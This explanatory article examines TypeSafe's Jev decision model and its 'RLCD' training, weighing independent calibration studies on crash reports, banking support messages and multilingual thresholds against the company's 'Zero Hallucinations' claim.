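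Almeida says RLCD aims for "answers with epistemically honest probabilities". On its website, TypeSafe AI contrasts this with RLHF, which it blames for overconfidence. That complaint has some support, since preference training often makes answer probabilities too extreme. According to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*, TypeSafe trained Jev only on synthetic data.

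TypeSafe has not published the details others would need to judge its method. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) notes that the company does not disclose the format of its training examples, the reward function or the loss. In an interview published on 18 October in Huxiu's *Typesafe发布Jev* (2026), Almeida said he doesn't want to train on users' requests because he expects that doing so would fit the model too closely to today's most common uses. He conceded that Jev's calibration and reliability had clear room for improvement. Ten days later, Brom still listed the architecture, size, data and reward as unpublished.

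Nobody outside the company knows whether TypeSafe's RLCD uses contrasted pairs. Tang and Zheng count reward models among the predecessors of Jev's interface because reward models also return a number instead of text. Developers often train reward models on pairs, but a similar output doesn't imply similar training, so reading RLCD as an extension of pairwise reward modeling is conjecture.

A more common guess is that RLCD rewards the model with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which favors honest probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents this as fact and lists calibration as something RLCD achieves "by construction". The guess is plausible, but TypeSafe has not confirmed it. Even a proper scoring rule would not guarantee calibration, because it only makes honest probabilities the best strategy in training. The model may not fully learn that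 strategy, or may be miscalibrated on new kinds of questions.

Other developers have built their own versions under the same name. *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes one, Eve-RLCD, which samples an answer $a$ and gives it the reward

$$c-p(a)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $p(a)$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.9 on messages where billing is right 70% of the time. The reward is 0.1 when billing is right and −0.9 when it is wrong, which averages −0.2, so training lowers the probability. At 0.7 the average reward is zero and the pressure stops. On average, these updates move the model in the direction that lowers the Brier score.

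Laya, an open model with the same interface as Jev, uses a different reward. According to *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), each training step adds random noise to the options' scores four times, rates the four resulting sets of probabilities with a combination of scoring rules, and favors those that did better than average. *Chinese Decision* (2026) adapts this reward for another family of models but does not measure its contribution. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) uses its own version, based on the Brier score, and describes it only as "RLCD-inspired". None of these rewards compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, but that is no evidence about what TypeSafe does.

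### Why a fixed list of answers doesn't prevent mistakes

Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, and the company promises "Zero Hallucinations" on its website. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* points out that this follows from the design, since Jev can only choose from a list of at most 255 options. It can't invent a fourth department for the customer's message or return a sentence where the program expects a number. But it can still send a technical problem to billing and assign that choice a probability of 0.97. If the right department is missing from the list, Jev has to divide all the probability among wrong ones.

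A fixed list can even produce something close to an invented detail. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to code police reports of car crashes. One question asked whether the report mentioned a medical episode, and another asked what kind, with "none" among the options. Jev put the probability of a medical episode at 50% or less in 189,733 reports, but still chose a specific kind of episode in 7,577 (4%) of them. Some of those choices may have been right and the first answer wrong, but a program that used only the second question would have recorded thousands of episodes that the first answer contradicted. The 4% rate was the highest among seven such follow-up questions, and the lowest was 0.03%.

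Tang and Zheng cite a more direct test by Sun and colleagues, who swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two options without moving the descriptions. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although all its answers were still well formed.

### Crash reports: probabilities that are not extreme enough

Rafe and Das ran the most careful of the early calibration tests. They asked Jev 27 questions about each of 195,857 Texas crash reports, for a total of $30.22. Three people trained in transportation safety then judged a sample of 400 reports, using the same written criteria as Jev and without seeing its answers. They judged what each report stated, not what had probably happened. After removing disputed and unclear cases, Rafe and Das had 2,416 judgments. They weighted these to represent the larger collection, which left about as much information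 as 1,265 equally weighted judgments.

Jev's F1 score was 0.908. One of two leading text models scored 0.059 higher, and the other's score was indistinguishable from Jev's. One of the text models was well calibrated when asked to state a probability, but Jev and the other text model were not.

Tang and Zheng report that Jev's average probability for "yes" was 4.8%, while the human judges answered "yes" 2.7% of the time. The calibration slope was 1.63. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means the probabilities should be further from 50%. If this were the only correction needed, a probability of 80% should have been 91%, and 20% should have been 9%.

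An underconfident model can overstate how often a rare event happens. Most crash reports don't mention a seizure or a pregnancy, so most of the correct probabilities are close to zero. Underconfidence moves them towards the middle, which makes each "no" less certain and raises the average probability of "yes". After Rafe and Das corrected the probabilities using half of the human-labeled reports, the calibration error on the other half fell by a factor of 3.3.

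Some of the error comes from the format of the probabilities, which had two decimals and were never below 0.01. If an event occurs in 0.4% of 150,000 reports, the true count is 600, but adding up Jev's probabilities would give at least 1,500. Better training can't fix this unless the model can also return smaller probabilities.

### Bank messages and a fair die: probabilities that are too extreme

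Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found the opposite error. Islam, a data engineer at the software company Verne, had Jev assign each message to one of 77 intents and compared its choices with the labels in a public dataset. Jev chose correctly 79.5% of the time, but its mean confidence was 88.1%. The standard error of the accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

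The gap between confidence and accuracy varied with the confidence level. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right. A program that accepts only the most confident answers would therefore do much better than the average error suggests.

Islam also quotes a stress test from GitHub in which Jev had to predict the roll of a fair die 400 times. It chose face 1 every time, assigning it a mean probability of 82.9%, and was right in 19.0% of trials, which is within the normal range for a fair die. Predicting die rolls is an unusual use of Jev, but the test has the advantage that the correct probability, one in six, is known.

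The type of question may be part of the problem. Tang and Zheng cite a simulation of people's choices in which researchers either asked Jev a single choice question or asked a yes/no question about each option and rescaled the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. Jev was much better calibrated with the yes/no questions. The probabilities from a choice question may reflect the model's top choice more than how often each option is true.

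### Zeros in one test and none in another

Rafe and Das saw no probability of zero in 2.4 million answers, but in Islam's test the correct intent had a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of messages, or about 76. Both studies used version 1.13 of Jev.

The results probably differ because the tests used different types of question. Rafe and Das asked 16 yes/no questions about each of 150,000 randomly chosen reports, for a total of 2.4 million answers. Islam asked a choice question with 77 options. If each option had a minimum probability of 0.01, the 76 that Jev did not choose would take up at least 0.76, leaving at most 0.24 for the top option. Yet many of Islam's answers had a confidence of 1.0, so choice questions must allow zeros. Since the API (the interface that programs use to reach Jev) rounds to two decimals, a zero may stand for any probability below 0.005. No published test has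 asked Jev the same question in both forms to confirm this explanation.

Tang and Zheng describe the range of 0.01 to 1.00 as a general property of Jev, but Islam's later results contradict this. A developer who relied on that range might take the logarithm of a probability and get an error when it is zero. Setting a lower threshold wouldn't recover Islam's 76 messages, because many of the wrong intents also had a probability of zero.

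### Why the direction of the error changes

Calibration depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose a phrase appears 20 times as often in reports when an event happened as when it didn't. In a dataset where the event happens in half of all cases, a report with this phrase should get a probability of 95%, but in one where it happens in 2% of cases, it should get only 29%. Jev receives one case at a time and usually isn't told how common the event is. A model that always gave such reports 60% would be underconfident in the first dataset and overconfident in the second.

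Similar options have a comparable effect, because a message can closely match one of 77 intents and still belong to a neighboring one. A police report that plainly mentions a seizure leaves little doubt. Wording adds to the variation. *TypedBench* (2026) found that rewording a rule changed its strongest model's accuracy by 24 points, and that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another.

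Averaging over several tasks can hide these errors. If a model always gives 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time on one task and 65% on another of the same size, its combined ECE is zero, although it is off by 15 points on each. Tang and Zheng cite a study of Jev as a detector of alignment failures in which something similar happened. Jev's ECE was 0.047 for all benchmarks together, but the median for single benchmarks was 0.168, because its average probability didn't match the failure rate in each.

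This may be why overall assessments of Jev's calibration differ. Brom cites Deußer and colleagues, who found it well calibrated on 37 datasets, and Sharma and colleagues, who found it systematically underconfident on a synthetic benchmark. A single temperature also can't correct every task, because overconfident probabilities need a temperature above 1, while a slope of 1.63 on yes/no questions corresponds to a temperature of about 0.6.

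Brom tested how well a correction carries over to other languages. He chose a confidence threshold on English requests to a voice assistant so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales (languages or regional versions of them). This is a hard test because English is Jev's main training language, but a company with customers in several countries could easily make the mistake of reusing an English threshold.

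Even within one population, a threshold that just reaches the target accuracy on a sample is often too low. Thresholds chosen this way missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations of Jev and Laya. If 96 of 100 accepted answers are right, the true accuracy could easily be as low as 90%. Brom recommends choosing a threshold for which the low end of the plausible range of true accuracy, rather than the observed accuracy, reaches the target.

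### Reading the claim that "RLCD improves calibration"

The claim could refer to any of several methods, each with different evidence. The table includes RLCR, whose name is easily confused with the others.

| Method | What researchers measured | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (2023) | Harmlessness, helpfulness and story quality, but not calibration | Its developers and a later team at Apple and Tsinghua University |
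| Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (TypeSafe, 2026) | Calibration of the finished model, with mixed results | Independent researchers and companies |
| Open models with their own "RLCD" | Accuracy or calibration of the finished model; in *Chinese Decision*, not the effect of the RLCD reward | Mostly their developers |
| Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR, 2025) | Calibration with and without the new reward, which greatly reduced the error on familiar questions | Its developers |

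No public evidence yet shows that TypeSafe's RLCD improves a model. Showing this would require comparing the same model with and without the RLCD stage on the same questions, and only TypeSafe can do that with Jev. Tang and Zheng note that the available evidence can't separate the effect of RLCD from the effects of Jev's size, data and architecture. TypeSafe's own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two leading models, so if both models make the same mistake, Jev gets credit for repeating it.

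Developers who want to use Jev do not need an answer to that question, because they can check its probabilities on their own task. In Islam's test, fitting a temperature on 50 labeled messages lowered the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.058.
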